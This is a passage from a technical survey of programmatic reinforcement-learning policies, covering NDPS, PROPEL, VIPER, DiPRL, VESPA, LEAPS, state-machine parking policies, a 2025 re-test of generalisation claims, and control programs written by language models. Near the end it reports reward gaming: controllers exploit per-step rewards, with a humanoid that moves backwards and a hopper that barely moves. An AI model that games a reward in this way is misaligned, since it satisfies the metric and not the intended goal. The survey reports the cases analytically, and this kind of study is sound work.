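Searching directly for a program that earns high reward is much harder, because a small change to a program can have a large and irregular effect on its reward. Suppose one program brakes slightly too late for the first bend and another never brakes. Both crash there and earn about the same reward, even though the first is nearly right. Comparing each program's actions with the network's reveals this difference.

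| Method | CG-Speedway-1, lap time | Aalborg, lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| NDPS without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No network to imitate | 2:07.09 | no success in 12 hours |
| No added situations (step 4) | no success in 12 hours | no success in 12 hours |
| No sketch | no success in 12 hours | no success in 12 hours |

The last row shows how much of the result depends on the person who wrote the sketch. The "if" contributed little, perhaps because the strip around the centre line covers only 0.1% of the range of track positions.

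### Slower but smoother driving

The programs were 13% slower than the network on the first track and 45% slower on Aalborg. They steered more smoothly, with a standard deviation of steering actions about a quarter of the network's on both tracks.

Verma and colleagues then made the two sensors that the programs depend on fail at random, which should have put the programs at a disadvantage. With each reading blocked half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the first track and 71 on Aalborg, while the programs drove 1,976 and 1,477 metres. The programs also completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where the network crashed. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) later re-examined this comparison.

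The language is not always what limits a program's score. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright for 200 steps, the best NDPS program averaged 183. Yet Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found a program with a single "if" that balances the pole for all 500 steps of a longer version:

```
if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity > 0:
    push left
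else:
    push right
```

The 2018 language can express a test like this one, so the earlier shortfall probably came from the search.

### What the racing proofs cover

Verma and colleagues used verification software to prove two facts about the Aalborg programs. The first is that the acceleration changes smoothly, by less than 0.49 from one step to the next, if the engine-speed readings in a short window change by less than 0.006 in total.

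A person can check this by hand. Switching targets changes the target by 0.04, which changes the output by at most (3.97 + 5 × 0.01) × 0.04, or about 0.16. The changing readings add at most (48.79 + 3.97 + 0.01) × 0.006, or about 0.32, for a total of about 0.48. Nobody could check the neural network this way. It had three layers of 600 units each, plus smaller layers, and the team judged it too large for the verification tools of the time.

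The second proof shows that the acceleration stays between −54.53 and 53.03 for all normal readings. The team acknowledges that this bound is not very useful, because the simulator already limits actions to a fixed range.

Neither proof shows that the car stays on the track. Proving that would also require a model of how the car and the track respond to each action. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes guarantees about single steps from guarantees about many steps in a row. The racing proofs cover only single steps, but "never leave the track" needs a guarantee about many steps in a row.

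### PROPEL: a teacher that stays close to the program

NDPS trains its network without regard to what a program can imitate. The network might use all 29 sensors in a way that no short program can reproduce, and the imitation then loses much of its skill. PROPEL, from Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, reduces this gap by training the network only as a small correction to the current program:

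action = program's action + λ × network's action,

where λ is a small number. Suppose the program sets the acceleration to 0.30, the network's output is 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The combined policy then uses 0.35.

PROPEL holds the program fixed and trains a network to correct it until the two together drive better. It then searches for a new program that imitates the combination, and repeats with a new correction. Each new program therefore only has to imitate something close to the previous one. The team proved that imitation errors do not build up from round to round, but the proof assumes that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which is hard to justify for a racing car.

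The table gives the median lap time in seconds over 25 training runs, followed by the share of runs that ended in a crash. "None" means that more than half the runs crashed. VIPER, described below, turns a trained network into a decision tree.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 313 / 0% | 323 / 0% | 244 / 0% | 340 / 0% | 403 / 0% |
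| Neural network | 79 / 24% | 90 / 28% | 101 / 40% | none / 68% | none / 92% |
| NDPS | 108 / 24% | 127 / 28% | 163 / 40% | none / 68% | none / 92% |
| PROPEL, short program | 94 / 4% | 119 / 4% | 147 / 12% | 125 / 16% | 257 / 16% |
| VIPER | 84 / 24% | 88 / 28% | 111 / 40% | none / 68% | none / 92% |
| PROPEL, decision tree | 78 / 4% | 79 / 4% | 110 / 16% | 119 / 24% | 236 / 36% |

NDPS and VIPER crashed exactly as often as the network, presumably because they had nothing useful to imitate when it failed. PROPEL did not depend on the network in this way because it started from the hand-written controller in the first row, which was slow but never crashed. PROPEL also failed on several tracks when the team started it from a trained network instead. Much of its reliability therefore came from the hand-written controller, which learning made faster but somewhat less reliable.

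The table also shows that a restrictive language can lead to slower policies. With the same algorithm, decision trees were faster than short programs on all five tracks, though they crashed more often on the three harder tracks.

### VIPER: imitating the decisions that matter

A decision tree is a program made entirely of nested "if" statements, each of which usually compares one sensor reading with one threshold. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses trees because existing software can analyse them quickly. Its algorithm, VIPER, builds on DAgger, an imitation method that works like steps 4 and 6 of NDPS. VIPER runs the current tree, records what the trained network would have done in each state, and fits a new tree to all the data collected so far.

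DAgger treats every disagreement with the teacher network as equally bad, which can be misleading. Bastani and colleagues illustrate this with a row of states that has a large reward just before the left end and a slightly smaller one at the right end. The teacher goes left and turns off at the large reward. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher in all but one state but misses the turn and earns nothing, whereas a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the maximum.

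VIPER therefore gives each state s the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the expected return if the network acts from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and the network acts afterwards. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. VIPER then draws its training examples in proportion to these weights.

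Suppose the parcel robot is on open, dry floor, where the expected return is 0.80. With γ = 0.99, a step in the wrong direction delays delivery by two steps and lowers the return to about 0.784, so the state has a weight of 0.016. Beside a puddle, a wrong step can end the run with a return of 0, so a state there with the same expected return has a weight of 0.80. The second state appears about 50 times as often in the training data, and more of the tree's limited number of tests go toward choosing the right action there.

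In the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that reached the maximum score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same result. For a score of 20, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459. Both methods received seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, so they did not have to interpret the screen. CartPole needed only three nodes, one for a test and two for actions. HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, was harder, and a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

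### A perfect score and a losing position

Bastani and colleagues had no mathematical model of the Atari game, so they could not prove that their decision tree always wins. They checked only how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per state. When a verification tool ran the same check on a neural network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

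To prove that a tree never loses, the researchers built a simpler Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. The researchers then described the game and the tree as a set of equations and inequalities, and used Z3, a program that either finds values satisfying such conditions or proves that none exist, to search for a losing position. Roughly, Z3 checked whether the ball could start in the upper half of the screen and fail to return there within 40 steps. If the ball always returns, the same argument applies again from its new position, so the tree never loses.

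Z3 found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The team could fix this either by adding a test at the top of the tree, with a safer action for that situation, or by making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the repaired player never loses. The original network did not fail from that starting position, but the team could not tell whether it failed from others.

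This is the best evidence for readable policies in either of the 2018 papers. The proof revealed an error that had not shown up in 50 perfect games, and a person could correct it by adding one line. But the proof depended on an exact model of a very simple game.

The proof for CartPole was weaker. It showed only that the pole stays up for the first 10 of an episode's 200 steps, and it used a linear approximation of the physics. The team also tested stability, meaning that the system settles at its target and stays there. A tree with a perfect score of 200 failed this test, as did the network it came from, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. So the team extracted a new tree from a different teacher and proved it stable in a small region around the upright position, again using an approximation of the physics.

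A proof about the parcel robot would have the same limits. Software might prove that the program never steers the robot onto a wet tile, but the proof would depend on a model of the wheels and the moisture sensor. It would not cover a dropped parcel unless someone had also asked the software to check for that.

### Trees too large to follow

A person would struggle to understand a tree with 769 nodes, even though software can analyse it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this criticism of VIPER. People can always trace the tests that led to an action, but they can't work out a deep tree's action in their heads. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, likewise find that programs extracted from networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably, and they study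 how to prune them after extraction.

According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees do not offer the best available trade-off between size and performance, so part of their size is avoidable. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also points to methods that construct readable policies without imitating a neural network.

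### Learning a program without a neural teacher

Training a program directly is difficult because gradient methods need small changes in the parameters to have small effects, whereas an "if" statement switches abruptly. π-PRL addresses this by training a blend of many programs. Each "if" combines both branches, weighted by probabilities that change smoothly, and the program's structure is represented by a probability distribution over possible structures. After training, π-PRL keeps only the most probable structure.

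This last step can ruin the policy. If one structure has a probability of 60% and the others share 40%, the final program loses everything the others contributed. Hu and colleagues show this with a simulated four-legged robot, whose performance collapsed at this step and did not recover even after an equal amount of further training.

Their method, DiPRL, gradually pushes the blend towards a single program during training. It limits the entropy H of the structure, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one structure has all the probability, using an adjustable multiplier like the one for the constraints on wet tiles. The share of probability discarded in the final step can never exceed H, so an entropy of 0.05 means that this step removes at most 5%. DiPRL produced the CartPole program with a single "if". Hu and colleagues report performance comparable to neural networks on several tasks.

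### Training on the counterexamples

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and called automatic repair an important next step. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) automates this repair. It starts with a decision tree trained directly by reinforcement learning and turns the verifier's counterexamples into training data.

The verifier represents all possible starting states as a box, with a range for each quantity, and splits the box wherever the tree's thresholds cross it, so that each piece leads to one action. It then calculates which states each piece could lead to one step later and encloses them in a new box. If no box reaches a forbidden state within the time limit, the policy is safe.

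If a box reaches a forbidden state, VESPA traces it back to states where the policy may still be able to avoid the failure, 10 steps earlier in CartPole. Half of the new training runs start from these earlier states, which ordinary training might never reach. The verifier then checks the new tree.

In CartPole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, well beyond the 10 steps proved in 2018 but less than half of the 200-step target. Two rounds achieved as much as ten rounds of the same procedure without counterexamples. In MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. Related proofs had covered only 15% to 30% of the starting positions.

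König and colleagues also found that none of the CartPole trees with a nearly perfect score could be verified for all 200 steps, and one could be verified for only 27. Those trees may still keep the pole up, because the verifier's boxes are slightly larger than the true sets of reachable states, so it can report a failure that could never happen. This overestimate does not undermine its proofs of safety, but they assume that each action has exactly one possible outcome, so a robot whose wheels sometimes slip would need a different model.

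## Do programs generalise better than neural networks?

A policy generalises if it still works in situations unlike those in training. Researchers check this with out-of-distribution tests, which systematically change something between training and testing, such as the size of a grid or the shape of a race track. Three studies published between 2018 and 2021 reported that programs passed such tests and that neural networks mostly failed them. In 2025 another team repeated the experiments with a few changes to the networks' training, and most of the difference disappeared.

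The parcel robot shows why the original claim is plausible. Suppose it learns its errand in a warehouse ten tiles wide and then has to work in one a hundred tiles wide. The program "step towards A until at A" works in both. A neural network that receives the robot's coordinates was never trained on coordinates above 10, so we can't predict how it will behave at 50. But the program is also given the direction of A, which the network has to work out from coordinates. A network that received the direction might do just as well.

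In the earliest of the three results, racing programs by Verma and colleagues completed laps on unfamiliar tracks where the neural network crashed. The other two results came from a grid world and a parking problem.

### LEAPS: a search among encoded programs

Karel is a simulated robot from a language for teaching beginners to program. It moves around a grid with walls and markers. It can check whether the cell ahead, to the left or to the right is clear, and whether there is a marker where it stands. It can move, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. Programs combine these with "if", "while" and "repeat". In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) give an example that puts a marker in every cell of an 8 × 8 grid. In plain words, it is:

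```
while there is no marker here:
    put down a marker
    move
    move
    while there is a marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

This program doesn't refer to the size of the grid. Its current line also serves as a memory, so the robot can act differently in the same surroundings at different points in the program.

*Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced LEAPS, a method that finds Karel programs from reward alone, with no sketch and no network to imitate. Building a program word by word through trial and error is very inefficient, so LEAPS first learns a kind of map on which similar programs lie close together, then searches that map.

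To make the map, the team generated 50,000 random programs that had nothing to do with any particular task and used 35,000 of them for training. One neural network, the encoder, turns each program into a list of numbers, and another, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a program. Three losses train them:

- **Text.** The decoded program should match the original word for word.
- **Behaviour.** The decoded program should take the same actions as the original. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" differ in text but do the same thing. The score is the share of actions before the first disagreement. If the original moves twice, turns left and moves again, and the copy turns right at the third step, the score is 2/4.
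- **Prediction.** A further network should be able to predict the program's actions from its numbers and the state of the grid.

For each new task, LEAPS searches the map with the cross-entropy method, without retraining the map. It samples many points, decodes each into a program, runs it and records its reward. It then samples again around the points with the highest rewards, and repeats.

The table gives average scores over five training runs, where 1 is the best possible. One network received the whole grid as input, while the other received only what a Karel program can check and had a recurrent layer for memory. VIPER, described earlier, turns a trained network into a decision tree.

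| Task | Network, whole grid | Network, local view | VIPER | LEAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs to a marker | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Four corners | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Add a marker to each existing one | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Clean a house | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Harvest every marker | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Stairs, 100 × 100 grid | 0.00* | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
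| Maze, 100 × 100 grid | 0.00* | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

*Trained from scratch on the large grid.

The last two rows are the evidence for generalisation. LEAPS found its programs on grids 12 and 8 cells wide, and they worked perfectly on grids 100 cells wide. The networks' zeros are harder to interpret. The network that saw the whole grid could not accept a larger one, so the team retrained it. Its failure shows only that a rare reward is hard to find in a huge grid. The local-view network had hardly learned to climb the small stairs, so it had little to transfer. Its drop from 1.00 to 0.04 in the maze is the only clear case of a network learning a task and then failing to generalise.

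### Searching the program text directly

LEAPS needs its map only if searching the programs themselves is harder. Carvalho and colleagues tested this with hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods:

1. Write a random Karel program and measure its reward.
2. Make up to 250 variations, each by deleting a random part of the program and generating new code in its place.
3. If a variation earns more reward, continue from that one.
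4. If none does, start again with a new random program.

With a budget of a million programs, hill climbing scored 1.00 on all six original tasks. So did a stronger method that searches the encoded map and keeps several good candidates at once. The map therefore contained good programs, and LEAPS's low scores on tasks such as cleaning the house seem to come from its search method and budget. Results for the two spaces differed on four harder tasks. HPRL, the second method in the table, extends LEAPS by joining several programs.

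| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Stronger search of the map | Hill climbing on program text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

In this version of DoorKey, the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker that opens a door and another 0.5 for reaching a goal behind it. Every search of the map stopped at the first 0.5, although the map contained better programs. When the team encoded a good program and searched from that point, they found one that scored about 0.72. But hill climbing from 10,000 random points on the map never reached such a program because it got stuck at local maxima, which are programs that no small change improves although better ones exist further away. Hill climbing on the program text got stuck less often on many tasks and no more often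 on the rest.

The map of programs had been trained to put similar behaviours close together, but it did this no better than the plain text of the programs, where small edits also tend to produce similar behaviour. Generating a variation from the map also took about 14 times as long. Later methods that learn such a map therefore have to beat a simple search that needs no training.

These searches also produced a program that looks unlikely to generalise. The best hill-climbing program for the harvesting task repeats "move, pick up a marker" 14 times before it turns. On an 8 × 8 grid, 14 moves always reach the end of a row, but on a 100 × 100 grid they usually stop partway. Nothing in the search penalised a number that fitted the training grid. However, anyone reading the program can spot the 14, which they could not do with a weight in a neural network.

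### State machines for leaving a parking space

A car parked in a tight space has to go forwards and backwards several times before it can pull out, and more times if the space is tighter. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) uses this as an example of tasks in which a policy must repeat a behaviour more often than it did in training.

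Their policies are state machines. A reward machine uses its state to decide which reward applies, but here the state, called a mode, decides how the agent acts. The learned parking policy has three modes besides the start and the end:

| Mode | Velocity | Steering | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards and left | 2.4 | 0.35 | Gap in front at most 0.31: go backwards. Car far enough out: straighten up. |
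| Backwards and right | −2.0 | −0.09 | Gap behind at most 0.33: go forwards. |
| Straighten up | 1.6 | −0.35 | Car parallel to the lane: stop. |

The car alternates between the first two modes until it is far enough out. The policy doesn't count the manoeuvres, so it can make five as easily as two.

Learning such a policy is difficult because a small change to a threshold can alter the whole sequence of modes. When the team tried to optimise a state machine directly, it performed poorly even in training. They therefore used a teacher and a student. For each starting position k, the teacher works out a sequence τₖ of actions and durations, without any loops. The student is a state machine that has to reproduce all these sequences. The two take turns:

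- The teacher looks for the sequence τ with the highest λR(τ) + log p(τ | student), where R is the reward and p is the probability that the current student would produce τ.
- The student looks for the state machine with the highest total of log p(τₖ | student) over all starting positions.

Many sequences get the car out. Without its second term, which takes the student into account, the teacher might choose a different sequence for every position, and no small state machine could reproduce them all. PROPEL keeps its network close to the current racing program for the same reason. Two rounds of exchange between teacher and student were enough for parking.

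In training, the parked cars were 12 to 13.5 metres apart, and in the test they were 11 to 12 metres apart. The state machine left the space safely in all 1,000 test runs. The neural network did almost perfectly in training but failed in the narrower spaces. Training the network on narrower spaces improved its test results at first, but then the training task became too hard and the results fell again. The state machines generalised well on all six control problems tested and perfectly on four of them, whereas the networks generalised on only two, a pendulum and a swimming robot.

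Inala and colleagues ran each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. This is a reasonable way to choose a policy, but it doesn't show how often each method works. Their teacher also used a mathematical model of the car, while the network had to learn by trial and error. They argue that this advantage matters little because the network did well in training without it.

### The 2025 re-test

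*Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, by Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, re-examined racing, Karel and parking to look for other explanations of the gap between programs and neural networks. The results below come from the 2025 version, which has a different title.

#### Racing: the programs drove more slowly

The racing programs took longer per lap than the network they imitated. A car that learns to drive one track at full speed may never need to brake there, and then it crashes at the first sharp bend on another track. The programs might therefore have succeeded on new tracks because they drove more slowly.

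To test this, Rajabpour and colleagues trained neural networks with the same algorithm, DDPG, and all 29 sensors, but halved β, the reward's weight on speed. Networks trained with the original weight crashed on every new track, whereas those trained with the lower weight drove more slowly and many could drive on new tracks.

| Training track | Networks that learned it | Of these, finished each new track |
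|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 | 13 of 30 | 76% (G-Track-2) and 69% (E-Road) |
| Aalborg | 4 of 15 | 100% (Alpine-2) and 100% (Ruudskogen) |

The percentages exclude networks that never learned to complete a lap of their own training track. About ten of all 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 could finish G-Track-2. A developer needs only one lap of the training track to find and discard the networks that fail there, so they waste computing time but do no harm on the road. The perfect result for Aalborg comes from four networks, and a method that works only half the time would have a one in 16 chance of succeeding with all four.

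The racing programs did better than the networks on the new tracks, finishing them in all three runs. But three runs are very few, and in the PROPEL experiments, 40% of runs of the same program search ended in a crash on Aalborg.

The re-test also suggests that the programs generalised partly because the search for them was weak. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that a search good enough to find faster programs would find ones that crash on new tracks too. If they are right, better search could make programmatic policies less safe outside training unless the reward also changes. Rewarding speed on one track does not specify that the car should handle any track, whatever form the policy takes.

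Neural networks can also generalise in Gran Turismo 7, a far more realistic racing simulator. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten, 2026) reports that a single neural policy reliably handled unfamiliar conditions, including unseen cars, without an explicit description of what had changed. This result adds to the re-test but doesn't confirm it, because new cars are a different challenge from new tracks.

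#### Karel: the networks had the wrong inputs

For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a plain neural network the robot's local view and last action. The last action serves as a small memory. On the stairs, the robot can see the same surroundings on the way up and on the way down, but it can use its last action to infer what it was doing.

After training on grids 8 or 12 cells wide, this network scored a perfect 1.00 on 100 × 100 grids in four of five tasks: the stairs, the maze, the four corners and adding a marker to each existing marker. Each score is an average over 30 training runs with ten starting positions each.

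The large grid was so easy because the network can receive only about 80 different inputs, and a larger grid adds no new ones. Each input combines a local view of four yes-or-no facts, which allow 16 combinations, with one of five possible last actions. In the maze, for example, a rule such as "follow the wall on the right" uses the same few inputs however large the maze is. The test is therefore hardly out-of-distribution for the policy, even though it is out-of-distribution when the whole grid is considered.

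The new network's simpler form of memory mattered as well as its local view. In the LEAPS experiments, the network with a local view had the same information about the robot's surroundings but scored 0.13 on the small stairs. It had to learn what to remember through its recurrent layer, while the new network received its last action as an input.

The new network also benefited from careful tuning and varied training. The team tuned five settings, which allowed 216 combinations, and chose the combination with the best training results. In several tasks, they trained the network on every possible placement of the robot and its goal. Training from varied starting positions teaches a policy to rely on its observations, because a memorised route fails when the start changes.

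On the fifth task, harvesting, the average score fell from 0.59 on the small grid to 0.04 on the large one. Part of this fall was unavoidable because the test allowed only 10,000 steps, and the robot needs one step to reach a marker and another to pick it up. With about 10,000 markers on the grid, even a perfect policy could collect only around half of them. But 0.04 is still far below 0.5, so this network didn't generalise on harvesting.

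*Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a theory of when a policy can transfer to a different task. Its title states the same idea as the Karel result, that a smaller description of the situation can carry over to a larger problem. In this theory, even an agent with unlimited data and computation only learns to solve its training task, so no learning algorithm can guarantee success on a test that is too different.

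#### Parking: neither kind of policy was reliable

For parking, the team trained 30 state machines with the 2020 method and 15 neural networks with a deep Q-network, which had outperformed two other algorithms in early trials. They tested each policy from 100 starting positions with training gaps and 100 with the narrower test gaps.

| Measure | State machines | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 0.26 | 0.86 |
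| Average success, narrower gaps | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Policies that solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies that solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

On average, the programs and the neural networks look equally poor in the narrower gaps. The networks' average success fell far more, but only because it started higher. Neither method has a clear advantage if the aim is to get out of a narrow space with a policy picked at random.

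A developer would not pick a policy at random, though. Suppose the developer trains a batch of policies and keeps only those that never fail in training. This leaves two state machines, which also solve every test position, and six networks, which all fail on at least one. This is the best evidence in the re-test that the form of the policy matters. But it depends on only two state machines, and a developer would have to train about 15 to get one that never fails in training.

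If two runs in 30 produce a perfect policy, the best of five runs will be perfect only about 29% of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been somewhat lucky with their 2020 result, or the re-test may have used their method less well than they did. Either way, only some of the machines that the method produces generalise, and most of the others had not even learned the training task.

### A maze that needs memory

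In the published version of their paper, Rajabpour and colleagues propose two conditions for generalisation: the representation must allow a policy that generalises, and the search must be able to find it. Inala and colleagues used nearly the same conditions in 2020 to argue for state machines. In the re-test, however, neural networks could meet both conditions in racing and in most of the Karel tasks. Both programs and networks can represent simple policies such as driving cautiously or following a wall.

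A benchmark would therefore show an advantage for programs only if its solution were hard for networks to represent or learn. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest problems that require a growing memory, such as a list of places still to visit. Their example is a maze with corridors two cells wide. In the ordinary Karel maze, the robot always has a wall beside it and can follow that wall to the goal. In the wider maze, the robot can lose contact with the walls, and it has to keep track of where it has been to find the shortest path.

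One experiment compared a neural network with a program produced by FunSearch. The network had a recurrent layer and was trained on 20 × 20 mazes using PPO. FunSearch repeatedly prompts a language model for improved versions of a program and keeps the ones that score well. After 21 rounds, it produced a Python program that uses breadth-first search. This standard algorithm keeps a queue of cells to check, and checks every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the goal is one of the shortest.

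| Policy | 20 × 20 mazes | 100 × 100 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Program found by FunSearch | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent network | 0.09 | 0.11 |

The program's success on the larger mazes is no surprise, because breadth-first search works on a map of any size. As a comparison between programs and networks, the experiment has several weaknesses:

- The program comes from a single run of FunSearch, while the network's scores are averages over 30 training runs.
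- Breadth-first search jumps between distant cells as it explores, which a robot walking through the maze can't do. The program manages this by reading the positions of the walls and the goal from the simulator and planning the whole route before the robot moves. The prompt told the language model how to get this information.
- The team describes the maze as one where the agent senses only nearby cells. A network limited to that view has a much harder problem than a program with a map.
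- The network did not learn the small mazes either, so there was no skill for it to generalise.
- Breadth-first search appears in every introductory course on algorithms. The language model probably knew it from its training data, so the reward had only to pick it out.

The experiment shows that a program can express a solution that works at any size, and that a search can find it. But the program was given the map while the network had only a local view, which is the same kind of mismatch that the re-test found in the earlier studies. A fairer experiment would give the network the map too, or give the program only the local view and require it to build its own map as the robot moved.

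*Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) gives better evidence that path-finding is a useful test. It tested language models, which are also neural networks, on shortest-path problems, and examined the effects of new maps and longer paths separately. The models transferred well to new maps but consistently failed when paths were longer than in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but did not extend this limit. Extra computation when answering improved performance but did not prevent the failures on longer paths. A correct breadth-first search program is limited only by time and memory.

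### Which differences to hold constant

The original studies compared whole systems, so they couldn't separate the effect of using a program from the effects of other differences between the systems. A domain-specific language also determines what the policy can observe and remember, and a slow or limited search can produce a cautious policy. In two of the three benchmarks, giving networks some of the same advantages removed most of the gap in generalisation. The evidence therefore doesn't support the general claim that programs generalise better because they are programs.

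The evidence does support a narrower claim about design. Someone who writes a language with "the cell ahead is clear" and no coordinates is specifying which facts should matter in every grid. In Karel, this improved generalisation for a neural network as well. The specification can also be wrong. If the parcel robot's language has no test for wet tiles, its programs will work the same way in a warehouse of any size, but they will send the robot through water in all of them.

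In the parking benchmark, a perfect training record predicted a perfect test record only for the state machines, so parking remains the strongest case for programs among the three original benchmarks. A larger experiment could settle whether this result was luck. It would need many more than 30 runs, the same observations and memory for both kinds of policy, and a count of every run that failed in training.

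## Control programs written by language models

When Verma and colleagues searched for racing programs without a sketch in 2018, they found none that worked after 12 hours of searching. Language models can now write control programs in Python without a sketch, a special-purpose language or a neural network to imitate. The person may specify little more than the reward, and the model has to supply the rest.

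### Play a game, read the record, rewrite

Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, asked a language model for a Python function that takes an observation and returns an action. The prompt listed the possible actions and explained the format of the observations, but gave neither the rules of the game nor a demonstration. The method then repeats three steps:

1. The program plays one game, with no further calls to the language model.
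2. The model receives the program, a record of the game and the score.
3. The model writes a revised program.

Each run lasted 20 games. The model always revised the latest program, while the system kept a copy of the best one.

The first tests used six Atari games and software that turns each frame into a list of objects with positions, sizes and velocities. In Pong, one program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. The model then changed the target and the tolerance:

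```
before:   target = ball height                            tolerance = 8 pixels
after:    target = ball height + 5 × vertical velocity    tolerance = 4 pixels
```

Suppose the ball and the paddle are both at height 100 and the ball is moving 3 pixels per step. The old program keeps the paddle still, while the new one moves it towards 115. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21, in the next game. Part of the improvement came from the prompt, which included advice to act on where objects are going and to use their velocities.

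The programs scored higher on all six games than PPO networks trained for 100,000 steps. Compared with PPO networks trained for 20 million steps, they scored higher on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, and lower on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The best Pong program took only 25,312 steps to find. The programs' scores come from the best game of each run, and each program played only once before the next revision, so luck may have raised them.

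Most revisions did not improve on the best program so far. Of 360 games, 72% scored below the previous best in the same run, and half of the winning programs appeared by about the fifth game. No program crashed or returned an invalid action, so the lower scores came from working code with worse tactics.

A finished program chose an action in 11.4 microseconds, compared with 76.5 microseconds for PPO. Planning with a game model written by a language model took 46 milliseconds per action, and asking a language model for every move took 1.29 seconds per move. Atari games run at about 60 frames per second, so about 77 frames would pass while the language model chose one move.

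### New physics for an old program

Ahmed and colleagues used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes, to test whether a program still works when the rules change. They wrote programs for the normal game and then changed gravity, drag, the strength of a flap, the speed of the pipes or the size of the gaps. Without modification, the three best programs all lasted the full 20,000 steps under stronger gravity, added drag, a mid-game increase in gravity and narrower gaps.

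Where a program failed, refitting only its numbers by trial and error in the changed game restored full survival in three of five cases and extended it in the other two. Refitting could not restore successful play when gravity was reversed, because the published program flaps when the bird is too low, and changing a threshold cannot make it flap when the bird is too high instead.

### Readable features, fitted weights

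A walking robot needs a number for each motor at every step, and a language model is poorly placed to guess dozens of interacting constants. For these tasks, Ahmed and colleagues had the model write only a list of features φ, and a search chose the weights W:

motor commands = clip(W · φ(observation, time)).

Here "clip" keeps each command within the motor's limits. For HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner, the model wrote 14 features, such as forward speed, body tilt and a sine wave that can serve as a rhythm. With six motors, this gives 14 × 6 = 84 weights. The search makes small random changes to the weights, runs the robot, and shifts them towards the changes that earned more reward. The model wrote six feature lists for each task and did not revise them. After fitting the weights, the team kept the best list.

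A person can read each feature, but working out how 84 weights combine to keep a robot running is much harder. The method still worked well on some tasks. HalfCheetah ran 213 metres in 1,000 steps. On nine of ten tasks, the method beat two systems that write a model of the physics and plan with it, but the comparison did not include PPO.

On other tasks, the controllers exploited rewards that could be earned without walking. The humanoid robot receives a reward for every time step it stays upright, and its controller earned 473 while moving 0.44 metres backwards in the median run. The controller for Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned 1,155 while covering less than 1.5 metres. A person who wanted these robots to walk would have to specify walking in the reward, as they would if the controller were a neural network.

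### Reading the simulator's source code

*Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave a coding agent the source code of each environment. A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run programs and act on the results. The agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, could read how actions change the state and what earns reward. It then wrote a program, tested it in up to 1,600 episodes and revised it as it saw fit. The finished programs received only the same observations as the competing neural networks.

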